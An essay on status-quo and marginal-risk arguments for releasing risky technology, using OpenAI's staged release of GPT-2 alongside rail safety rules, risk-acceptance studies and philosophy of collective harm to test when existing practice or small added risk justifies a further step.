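# Status-quo arguments for further steps in risky technology

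## What a status-quo argument says

A status-quo argument defends a risky practice, or a further step in it, by pointing to comparable practices or risks that already exist. A step here is one expansion of what a technology can do or who can get it. The argument appears in many fields. A factory owner defends a new chimney by pointing to the smoke from neighboring chimneys, and the maker of a new implant compares it with one that surgeons already use. Companies that build the strongest AI systems have written versions of the argument into their safety policies.

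People who reason this way often conflate several arguments, each of which can fail for its own reasons. An early case from AI is one example.

### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models, and Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as "concerns about malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. Reporters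 shortened this to "too dangerous to release", a phrase that The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* used again in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model hoping mainly to gain time for discussion, and it conceded from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. In May it released a larger version, remarking that many others could already train something similar. In August it released a version half the size of the full model. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

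That same month two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience of language modelling, published their own full-size copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the training cost at about $50,000. Five years later, training a model of that class cost around $20 (Willison, 2024). In September the software company Salesforce released a model with 1.63 billion parameters, which *CTRL* (2019) described as the largest public language model so far. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

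OpenAI explained the final release partly by pointing to what was already available. Larger models had appeared since August. Readers in a survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and motivated people could build such models anyway. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, added that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions.

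In today's terms, GPT-2 was arguably "frontier AI" in early 2019. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In November 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so nobody can undo the release. OpenAI did not release another open-weight model until August 2025. In 2019 it had no safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with such a framework by October 2025. Some of the frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has fielded a comparable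 model with weaker ones.

### Three arguments

Gokaslan and Cohen gave two reasons for publishing their copy of GPT-2: other people could replicate the model too, and large language models were the best available means of countering machine-written text. The first reason suggests that publication did little harm, and the second that it did some good. Another argument circulating at the time drew on older tools for making fakes. In the versions below, italics mark the premise each argument depends on most.

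The argument from existing practice appeals to consistency. In 2019 its proponents drew a comparison with Photoshop, which had let people fake photographs for years without anyone proposing to withdraw it.

1. Society permits practice A, and is right to.
2. *The new practice B resembles A in every respect that bears on whether society should permit it.*
3. Like cases deserve like treatment.
4. Therefore B is permissible.

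A single relevant difference makes premise 2 false. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* offered two: fake media had never been so easy to produce, and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The first is a difference in the tool, and the second is a change in the world since people accepted Photoshop. The argument also sets no limit on how much harm B may add. If society rightly tolerates a great deal of damage from A, B may do as much.

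The added-risk argument is about how much risk a further step would add, and it does not appeal to permission. Most of the reasons OpenAI gave in November 2019 are of this kind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a current version, which is that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

1. A risk exists already, and will persist whether or not the actor takes the step.
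2. *The step would add little to that risk.*
3. A step that adds little risk and brings some benefit is acceptable.
4. Therefore the step is acceptable.

For premise 2, it doesn't matter whether anyone was right to create the existing risk. The source could be a reckless rival or a criminal. The premise would be false, however, if the existing alternative turned out to be a poor substitute, as one copy of GPT-2 did. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a copy in 2019, with the same 1.5 billion parameters as the original, and at first meant to publish it. *Addendum*, Leahy's follow-up post, reports that the copy scored 43.79 on one standard test of prediction, where lower is better, compared with 18.67 for OpenAI's model. On another, the copy scored 109.47 and OpenAI's model 8.63. Anyone who had cited Leahy's model as proof that GPT-2's abilities were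 already available would have been mistaken. Leahy decided against release, partly because even a weak copy could help someone build a stronger one faster.

Premise 2 also fails if the step brings an existing capability to new people. A would-be attacker may not know that a riskier model exists, as Williams and colleagues point out, or may find it too awkward to run.

The bolder claim in the participation argument is that abstaining would leave things worse. Vanya Cohen made this argument about GPT-2 in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

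1. If the actor abstains, others will take the same step or one much like it.
2. *Things will go better if the actor takes part than if it abstains.*
3. An actor may choose the course under which things go better.
4. Therefore the actor may take part.

Premise 1 concerns replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if one actor held back. In 2019 the evidence was mixed. Leahy kept the copy private, and the AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing its own large version. But the Brown students published theirs, and a model becomes available once any one group publishes it.

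Even when replaceability is high, premise 2 is false if taking part makes the others hurry, if the promised good never arrives, or if it would have arrived anyway. The premise compares two futures, and anyone will see only one of them. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 shows how hard the comparison can be even afterwards. Alongside the full model, the company published a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. OpenAI judged the detector too inaccurate to use alone and acknowledged that it would also help adversaries evade detection.

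The added-risk and participation arguments are easy to confuse because both compare a world with the step to a world without it. But if the step adds a large risk, the added-risk argument fails, while the participation argument can still hold provided the step also brings a larger benefit.

### Absolute, marginal and cumulative risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, turns this into a single number, the expected harm over a stated period. To get it, one multiplies the harm *h* of each possible outcome ω by its probability *p* and adds up the results:

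$$R = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,h(\omega)$$

An invented example shows how one product can have several different risks in this sense. Suppose a country without text generators suffers 100 large frauds a year, each costing the victim $10,000. A company releases model A, and the number rises to 110. A second company releases model B, which can do everything A can and slightly more, and the number rises to 112. Fraudsters use B in 40 of the 112 frauds, but they would have committed 38 of those without it, with A or by hand.

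B's absolute risk is the whole risk it poses, regardless of what else exists, which is 40 frauds, or $400,000, a year. Its marginal risk is what it adds to a stated baseline, the situation the new step is compared with. Compared with a world that already contains A, B adds 2 frauds, or $20,000. Compared with the world before text generators, it adds 12, or $120,000, because B alone would have brought the total to 112. The world before text generators is a fixed baseline because it stays tied to a past date, while a moving baseline includes whatever companies have released since. B's risk is therefore $400,000, $120,000 or $20,000 a year, depending on whether one means absolute or marginal risk and, if marginal, which baseline one uses.

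Suppose four more companies then each release a model that adds 2 frauds a year, bringing the total to 120. Each of the four can truthfully report a marginal risk of $20,000 a year, because its baseline includes the frauds added by earlier models. The cumulative risk, meaning the total from a series of steps or from many actors, is 20 frauds or $200,000 a year above the country's starting level.

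The choice of baseline mattered in the GPT-2 case too. When OpenAI called the gain in credibility small, it was comparing the full model with the version it had already released in August, a difference of 0.19 points. Compared with the May version, which had scored 6.07, the gain was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. Both figures measure credibility rather than harm, so they don't show how many people GPT-2 would have deceived.

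There are still practical reasons to use marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and past data on them is thin, so Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. In those cases, the marginal risk compared with a world without AI is the same as the absolute risk.

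*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase as an actual amount of harm rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Even a correct figure for expected harm leaves out the risk profile: how likely and how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it, and whether failures come one at a time or all together. Model B's extra $20,000 a year comes from two ordinary frauds. Another model might add no ordinary frauds but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $20 million theft that wipes out a pension fund. Its expected harm is also $20,000 a year, but the loss would be much rarer and more severe.

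### Permissible, blameless or wise

Someone who says that OpenAI was right to release GPT-2 may mean that the release was permissible, that OpenAI was blameless, or that allowing the release was wise policy. A step is permissible if it breaks no duty. The person who takes it is blameless if nobody has good grounds to reproach them. This can be true even if the act was wrong, for instance because they could not have known better. Allowing the step is wise policy if a rule letting everyone in the same position take it works out well.

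A driver who runs a red light on an empty road harms no one and perhaps deserves little blame, but a rule that let all drivers decide when a road is empty would still be a bad one. Similarly, OpenAI may have been blameless in November 2019, given what it knew, even if it would be a bad rule to let every laboratory release anything that others have roughly matched.

An exchange in the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, depends on this difference. Krueger criticizes the habit of judging a dangerous AI system only by what it adds to the danger from everyone else's. A commenter objected that developers don't justify themselves that way, and that they build such systems because they think their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. The commenter was replacing an added-risk argument with a participation argument. Krueger replied that he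 was criticizing the adoption of marginal risk as an institutional standard, and the risk-taking that standard permits, rather than any particular person's reasons. His criticism of the standard would still need an answer even if the developers were sincere and correct about their own effect on the odds.

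## The case that what is already allowed sets the standard

The argument from existing practice rests on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, which hardly anyone rejects. If a city lets one bakery run its ovens from four in the morning, it should either give a second bakery on the same street the same permission or have a reason for refusing, and the fact that the second bakery is new doesn't count as one. Likewise, anyone who would forbid a new technology while tolerating an old one has to name a relevant difference between them.

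This demand is reasonable, because people often judge new dangers more harshly than equal dangers they grew up with. A ban that covers only newcomers also protects the firms already in the market. It can even lead to more deaths, because a regulator who rejects an imperfect new train that is safer than the old one keeps passengers on the more dangerous train.

When a practice has lasted for decades, people have seen its accidents, complained, sued and made repairs. Its survival is also arguably some evidence that they can live with it in its current form.

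### Risks that people already accept

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to quantify that last idea. He argued in *Social benefit versus technological risk* that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics should reveal where the balance lies. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this method of inferring what people want from what they do.

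Starr estimated two quantities for each of a range of activities. The risk was the number of deaths per hour of exposure. The benefit was a sum of money. For activities that people choose, such as hunting, skiing or flying a private plane, Starr used what an average participant spends on them. For those that people can hardly avoid, such as living with electric power, Starr used the contribution to an average person's income. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the three main results:

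- The public seems willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- People seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks. Starr put it at about one death per million hours of life, or a little under 1% a year.
- The risk that people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so that twice the benefit buys eight times the risk.

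Suppose skiers accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. By Starr's ratio, people who live near a power station and get a comparable benefit from it would accept about 1 in 10 million. Starr's method therefore already accounts for one relevant difference, whether people choose the risk. To be defended by comparison with skiing, a power station would have to be about a thousand times safer.

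Starr's numbers changed considerably when Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with his own data. Part of the evidence for the cube relationship came from miners, whose wages were higher where accident rates were higher. But most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for that, the relationship between risk and extra pay became roughly a straight line. The voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a cube, and the involuntary ones fitted roughly a sixth power, though with only three data points. Because the two curves cross, the ratio between them is not constant, and Otway and Cohen called any single figure for it speculative. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another plausible method gave about $100.

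Otway and Cohen did think that choice and personal control affect which risks people accept. They also noted that Starr had included proper caveats, but that others were citing the results as if they were laws of behavior. The factor of 1,000 is too unreliable to set a limit for anything, but it is much safer to rely on the underlying observation that people accept more danger when they choose it.

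### The rail rule

European railways have a version of the argument that avoids comparing unrelated risks, such as those of power stations and skiing. French engineers call it GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new rail system must have an overall risk no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. Because the comparison is of overall risk, designers may introduce a new hazard if they remove a larger one. For example, a driverless metro may add a hazard at the platform doors if removing driver error reduces risk by more.

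GAMAB is one of several principles in EN 50126, a European standard that covers a rail system from concept to decommissioning. Railway News' *EN 50126 RAMS Standard* (2026) dates the standard to 1999. A German principle in the same standard is closer to Starr's yardstick. It takes the lowest death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year for children between 5 and 15, and allows a new transport system to add at most a twentieth of that.

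European Union law contains a similar comparison. The rail safety consultant Jan van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, explains that anyone who alters a railway must analyze the risks and can show that they are acceptable in three ways: by following codes of practice, by comparing the altered system with a similar existing one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. His example of the second way is the station platform, which builders have constructed in more or less the same way for over 170 years. In Regulation 402/2013, the European Commission (2013) requires that the older system has proved acceptably safe in use, works under similar conditions, and would still win the authorities' approval today, so being in use already isn't enough.

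Van Veen notes that the method assumes the present situation is safe. This is a fair assumption for Western European railways, where serious accidents are very rare. But van Veen doubts that it will automatically stay fair, because new techniques are making the system more complex and its parts interact.

### When everyone is doing it

Rail engineers compare a new system with one that a regulator has approved. In business people often appeal to something weaker, a practice that is merely common, such as paying bribes in a country where every competitor pays them. The ethicist Ronald Green examined this appeal in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991). Green was looking for cases in which joining in is justified, as opposed to wrong but excusable, and proposed five conditions. In outline:

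1. Refraining would bring serious and unavoidable harm on the agent, or on people the agent is responsible for. Losing some profit is not enough, but going out of business could be.
2. Joining in does not itself do comparable direct harm to others.
3. Joining in does not encourage more of the bad behavior. Here Green considers what would happen if everybody knew that people in this position may act this way.
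4. Refraining would not discourage others from the behavior.
5. Refraining would unavoidably lead to serious harm to other people, worse than the harm of joining in.

The third and fourth conditions correct an older argument that Green quotes from the philosopher Kurt Baier. Baier held that the only reason to refrain from such conduct is to avert its bad consequences, so if others will cause them anyway, nobody has a reason to make the sacrifice. Green found this incomplete because an act can also set an example. A firm that pays an extortionist may keep its contract, but it also shows extortionists that firms will pay.

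Green named the fifth condition after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose leaders often argued that their cooperation prevented even worse suffering. Green considered the argument logically valid, but events usually proved it tragically mistaken on the facts. Green did not think this condition was enough on its own either, because even someone who could save lives by giving in to a threat has to consider whether doing so invites more threats.

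Richard De George objected in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a moral justification for an otherwise immoral act. Parents, for example, don't accept it from their children. Green replied in *Everyone's Doing It* (1991). As the conditions stand, though, the two positions are closer than they look. The conditions require evidence that the common behavior makes abstaining ruinous or pointless, so a wrong doesn't become right just by being common.

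An AI laboratory that cites its rivals' conduct would therefore have to prove a good deal. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have claimed in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 would ruin it. It was also doubtful that the fourth condition was met, since Leahy and Hugging Face both kept large models private that year, perhaps partly because of OpenAI's example.

### What past acceptance shows

Starr's method and the rail rule both assume that people have accepted the risks they already live with. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues questioned this assumption in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*. People may have lived with a danger because they didn't know about it, like many asbestos workers, or because they had no choice, like a miner in a town with one employer. A safety standard based on such behavior carries past ignorance and inequality into future rules.

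People can also come to accept a technology because it is already in use. Many people regarded Louise Brown, the first child born through in vitro fertilization, as a monster or a miracle, but a few decades later the procedure had become ordinary. The Dutch Embryo Act banned the creation of embryos for research but scheduled a review of the ban after five years to see whether moral views had changed. If people approve of a practice mainly because they have got used to it, their approval is weak evidence that it was a good idea.

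Defenders of the method can answer that the alternatives have faults too. Accident statistics show what societies did when something was at stake, rather than what people say in surveys about imaginary choices, and Otway and Cohen count this as the method's obvious advantage. People can also learn about a technology as they get used to it, for example when the harms they feared don't appear. And a regulator can restrict the comparison to practices that people understood and could refuse, or to those that an authority would still approve today, as the European rail regulation does.

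This answer seems right to me for station platforms but much weaker for anything recent, because trial and error needs time for the errors to show. A product that reached the market two years ago may already be legal and popular even though no one yet knows its effects.

### A whole trade can lag behind

Even an informed and freely chosen practice may be unreasonable. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and the crews of other tugs had heard them and taken shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers, though their owners could point out that most tug companies didn't supply any.

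The appeals court still held the owners liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but never strictly sets the standard of prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio receiver was cheap, and the tugs would have gone into port if they had carried one.

Under the ruling, what most of a trade does is still evidence of what is reasonable, and courts have often let doctors rely on it. The tug owners lost because a better precaution was available at small cost. A defendant who follows common practice is in a stronger position when no such precaution exists. For a new technology, then, one has to ask both whether rivals take the same care and what precautions they could all afford.

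### Smaller than an accepted risk

A popular argument holds that because people accept the risk of lightning, they should also accept a chemical that poses a smaller risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this the sheer size fallacy in *Fallacies of risk* (2004). In a passage reprinted on a climate blog (Curry 2013, *Fallacies of risk*), he explains that nobody gets to choose between the chemical and the lightning. Comparing two things can settle a decision only if they are alternatives in that decision. A farmer choosing a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of doing without one.

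People normally accept a risk as part of a package that includes benefits. They live with some large risks because the benefits are large or because they can't escape them. A smaller risk with no benefit may be less worth taking. Hansson also lists the converse fallacy, which opponents of technology commit when they reject something merely because it is riskier than another thing society has rejected.

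Comparisons between separate decisions still expose inconsistency. If a government spends heavily to remove one danger and ignores a larger one that it could remove cheaply, something has probably gone wrong. But this comparison includes the cost of prevention as well as the size of the dangers, and it shows only that the government should review both decisions, not that it was right to tolerate the larger danger.

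The demand to name a relevant difference can also become a demand to prove one. Hansson describes a proof-seeking fallacy, in which someone concludes that no action is needed because there is no scientific proof of danger. Scientists require strong evidence because they especially want to avoid announcing effects that don't exist. With a possibly toxic substance, however, missing a real effect is often the worse mistake. So a critic of a new practice should have to name a difference and give fair evidence for it, but shouldn't have to wait for laboratory certainty while exposure continues.

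### Promised benefits

If risks and benefits have to be judged together, the new practice must resemble the old one in its benefits as well as its risks. The evidence for the new practice's benefits is usually weaker, because they are forecast and not yet observed.

In *High hopes and automatic escalators* (2007), the bioethicists Holm and Takala criticize a common way of filling that gap, which they call the "automatic escalator." Defenders of a new technology, such as research on embryonic stem cells, admit that it has moral costs but claim that it will lead to great goods, such as cures for many diseases. They conclude that society should pursue it despite the costs. Holm and Takala regard this as a slippery-slope argument in reverse, because the predicted slide is toward something good.

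Holm and Takala find two weaknesses in the prediction of cures. Enthusiasts had promised similar cures from gene therapy, stem cells and nanotechnology, so any one of these might turn out to be unnecessary. The moral harms also usually come long before anyone knows whether the cures will arrive. Holm and Takala describe a related argument, which they call the hopeful principle, that the mere suspicion that research will bring a cure creates a duty to promote it. They observe that science enthusiasts would not be impressed if someone made the same argument for homeopathy instead of genetic research.

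Holm and Takala accept that a possible benefit is a reason to pursue something, but they object to using it to justify an unspecified list of sacrifices. They don't count only proven benefits, which would be too strict because nobody could then begin any research. A defender can answer their objection by naming a particular benefit, giving evidence that this technology will deliver it, and weighing it against particular sacrifices.

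### Running the comparison backwards

Consistency alone doesn't determine which of two practices has to change. If an existing practice is permissible and a proposed one is like it, the proposed one is permissible too. But if the proposed one is plainly wrong, then the existing one is also wrong.

Both moves appeared in the debate over nanotechnology in the early 2000s. Promoters first called the technology a revolution, which attracted money and allies. Critics answered that a revolution has unknown effects. Promoters then played down the novelty by pointing out that soot and diesel exhaust had always contained particles of that size. But anyone who worries that manufactured nanotubes are toxic can take the comparison as a reason to worry about exhaust too. Similarly, if cloning farm animals is wrong because it treats living things as commodities, much of ordinary industrial farming looks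 wrong for the same reason.

A defender of the new practice might reply that it is too late to withdraw the old one because people depend on it. That may be a good reason to tolerate diesel engines for a while, but it doesn't apply to a product that has not been released, because nobody depends on it yet.

### The reversal test

The objections so far have mostly favored caution, but philosophers have also developed a test for excessive attachment to the status quo. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence through genetic engineering. Many people feel that using it would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering everyone's intelligence would be good. If they say that would be bad too, they imply that the present level is about the best available, and they owe a reason for thinking so.

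LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes the rationale for the test, which is that a quantity like intelligence can take many values and only a few of them can be even locally best. It would be a coincidence if the current value were one of these. People who think it is but can't explain why may be showing status quo bias, a preference for something because it already exists.

People who prefer the status quo might point to the risks of the change or the drawbacks of the transition. Bostrom and Ord have a second test for such cases, the double reversal. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will slowly damage everyone's brain. Doctors offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they ever were. Keeping the old level of intelligence would now require an intervention,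 and someone who opposes damaging people's brains to do so has trouble maintaining that the old level was best. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) says a second test is needed because people estimate risks badly and tend to exaggerate the short-term drawbacks of change.

Bostrom and Ord concede that a preference for the status quo can be justified. Clarke (2016) argues that their reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognize, and that they missed a way to meet the burden of proof it imposes.

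Either side in a dispute over risky technology can fail the test. Take again the invented country where model A raised large frauds from 100 to 110 a year, and suppose a company wants to release another text generator. An opponent who says the country already has enough text generators can be asked whether it would be better off without model A. If the opponent says yes, they consistently favor fewer text generators and show no sign of bias. If they say no, they have to explain why the right place to stop is just after model A. The reason might be that businesses now rely on A, or that the new model's effects are much less certain.

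A defender might treat A's ten frauds as the measure of acceptable risk, so that a model causing ten more is fine and one causing fifty is not. If the defender would have accepted fifty had A caused fifty, the limit depends on how much harm A happened to cause. Starr would reply that trial and error had found the right level, but a recent model has been through little trial and error. Another defender might hold that more text generators are better than fewer, even counting the frauds. That view passes the reversal test, but it no longer depends on existing practice, so its defender needs evidence that the new model's benefits outweigh its harms.

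### Replacing a risk and adding one

The rail rule avoids several of these objections because a new train normally replaces an old one, so the two are alternatives in a single decision, as Hansson requires. If the new train is at least as safe and carries the same passengers, the total risk can't go up, even if the old train was more dangerous than it should have been.

A standard based on safety per trip allows more deaths when traffic grows. Suppose an old line carries 10 million passengers a year and averages one death a year. A new line with the same risk per trip attracts 15 million passengers, so it averages 1.5 deaths. Whether the country is worse off depends on what the extra 5 million did before. If they used to drive, they are probably safer now, but if they used to stay at home, the new line has added half a death a year.

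A simple formula covers the cases between full replacement and pure addition. Let $R_{\text{old}}$ be the yearly harm that the old system caused before the change, $s$ the share of that harm that disappears because people switch, and $R_{\text{new}}$ the yearly harm that the new system causes. The total afterwards is

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-s)\,R_{\text{old}} + R_{\text{new}}$$

The total stays level or falls only if $R_{\text{new}} \le s\,R_{\text{old}}$. If the new system fully replaces the old one, $s$ is 1 and the new system can be as harmful as the old one without raising the total. If it only adds to the old one, $s$ is 0 and any harm it does raises the total.

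Suppose a country has 110 frauds a year, ten of them caused by model A, and A's developer builds model C, which also causes ten. If the developer withdraws A and C takes over its work, the total stays at 110. If A remains and C attracts only new users, the total rises to 120. If A remains but C displaces 60% of the harm from A, the total is 114, and C could cause no more than six frauds without pushing the total above 110. In all three cases C is no more dangerous than the model already available, even though total fraud rises in two of them.

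The formula can also support release. If C causes only five frauds a year and fully replaces A, the total falls to 105, so a regulator who blocks C allows five avoidable frauds a year.

Which case applies depends partly on how the developer distributes its models. A company that runs its models on its own computers can switch off the old one when it releases a new one. It can't withdraw an open-weight model, because other people have copies. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, the smaller versions from earlier that year stayed in circulation. Users may still switch to the better model, which removes some of the old harm, but a stronger model also attracts people who had no use for the weaker one.

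Calling a stronger model equivalent to an older one raises another difficulty. Rail engineers compare systems that do the same job and have a long accident record. A new AI model is usually worth releasing because it can do things its predecessor couldn't, so the predecessor's record doesn't cover those abilities. Van Veen warns that with something totally new, most of the data in a risk estimate are educated guesses, and people can identify only the risks they can imagine.

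To benefit from the rail rule, a developer would therefore have to count the harm from new abilities, and either retire the old model or show that enough of its harmful use has moved to the new one. If it does neither, it needs to argue that the extra harm is small enough to accept.

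## The case that only the added risk counts

A developer who says that the extra harm is small enough to accept is relying on the general principle that an act should be judged by the difference it makes. Under this principle, harm that would happen whether or not the act goes ahead doesn't count against it, however bad that harm is.

The best defence of this principle is that safeguards have drawbacks. The monitoring that OpenAI built for its model Astra requires about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Filters also block honest users, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. Stricter requirements delay new models, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges. People should accept these drawbacks if they get some protection in return.

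In the invented country described earlier, which has 112 large frauds a year, fraudsters use model B in 40 cases but would have managed 38 of those without it. A filter that kept every fraudster away from B would therefore prevent two frauds, or $20,000 in losses. If the filter costs $500,000 a year, and spending the same money on training bank staff would prevent ten frauds, then choosing the filter over the training leaves eight more people defrauded.

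### Beans and Sunday drives

Almost anyone who joins in a large collective harm can claim to make no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes and eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

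Glover answers that harm of this kind is divisible. If it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm rather than none. In the second raid, each bandit does each of a hundred people a hundredth of the harm of losing a lunch. That adds up to one lost lunch per bandit, the same as in the first raid.

Someone who judges acts by the difference they make can accept all of this, because each bandit does make a difference. If one had stayed at home, a hundred more beans would have remained in the bowls. The bandits' mistake is to treat a small difference as no difference. An AI developer can make the same mistake. If a model gives each of 100 million users an extra one-in-10-million chance of serious injury, no user could detect the change, but the developer should expect ten more serious injuries.

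Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended a much more permissive conclusion in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), an essay about climate change. He asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun. Global warming will happen whether or not he goes, and his drive alone would not bring it about. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood because of heavy rain. He considered a long list of moral principles and found none that clearly forbids the drive.

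Glover's bandits are an obvious problem for this view, since emissions add up as beans do. Each drive adds a little carbon dioxide to the air, which causes a little more warming. Sinnott-Armstrong's case is stronger if the climate responds in jumps, so that most individual drives have no effect on it. Glover himself made the same distinction, treating elections differently from beans because a single vote doesn't affect who wins unless it decides the result.

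Sinnott-Armstrong thought that governments have to act, and that citizens should press them to do so, even while enjoying the drives they are trying to outlaw. This position is coherent, and some AI companies have taken a similar one.

### The chance of tipping a threshold

If harm comes in jumps, the natural question is how likely a given act is to cause one. Shelly Kagan worked this out in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), using the example of someone who buys a chicken from a butcher. The butcher doesn't order chickens one at a time. They come in crates of 25, and the butcher orders another crate each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases therefore have no effect on the farm. But one purchase in 25 triggers an order, and that order means 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold since the last order should expect an effect of

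$$\frac{1}{25}\times 25 = 1 \text{ chicken}$$

The large effect offsets the small chance, so the customer should treat the purchase as if it killed one chicken. Kagan thought this answered the general excuse that one person's act makes no difference, because where enough acts together do harm, at least one of them must trigger it, and nobody can be sure that their own act isn't the one.

The calculation works only if each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of being the 25th. Mark Budolfson argued in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that real supply chains contain slack, which can make one purchase far less likely to change an order. Suppose a shop orders 100 chickens every week, normally sells about 90, and throws away the rest. It cuts its order by 25 only if weekly sales fall below 75. If the chance that one customer's decision takes sales below 75 is 1 in 10,000, the expected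 effect of not buying is 25 divided by 10,000, or 0.0025 chickens, one four-hundredth of Kagan's figure.

But if all 90 customers stopped buying, the shop would stop ordering, which would spare 100 chickens a week. That is more than one per customer, even though each customer alone would have spared almost none. An average share of the total is therefore a poor guide to the effect of one act, and the effect of one act is a poor guide to what happens if everybody does the same. (Derek Parfit used cases like this to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set.)

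In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), a reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argued that he had not shown that every collective harm has a tipping point. A pain might grow from mild to terrible over a thousand tiny increases, none of which makes it feel any worse. In that case, no single increase has a chance of causing a jump in harm.

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggested another test. An act can help to bring about a result that doesn't depend on it, as long as the result could still fail to come about for lack of such acts. In AI, if a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model and thousands of people have copies, another company's filter can no longer help, because nobody can keep that ability out of circulation. If the rival instead runs the model on its own computers, the filter can still help, because the rival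 may fix or withdraw the model, or a government may step in.

None of these philosophers lets a developer assume that the added risk is small. Someone has to measure it, because Kagan's calculation includes even a remote chance of triggering a disaster, and Budolfson's objection to that calculation depends on how much slack there is.

### Six steps for open models

In AI, the demand for such measurements became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. In 2023 critics were publishing experiments in which an open model gave someone dangerous information, without checking whether the person could have found it with a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for filling this gap in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps, illustrated here with fraudulent emails that pretend to come from someone the victim knows:

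1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how. Here, criminals would use an open model to write personal messages to employees and steal their passwords.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Criminals already write such messages by hand, and they can also use closed models.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email providers block many of these messages, and browsers warn about fake login pages.
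4. Find evidence of the marginal risk. Do messages from the open model fool more people, or cost less, than the ones criminals send now?
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk. If the filters work regardless of who wrote the message, they may need little change.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether criminals have the skill to run the model.

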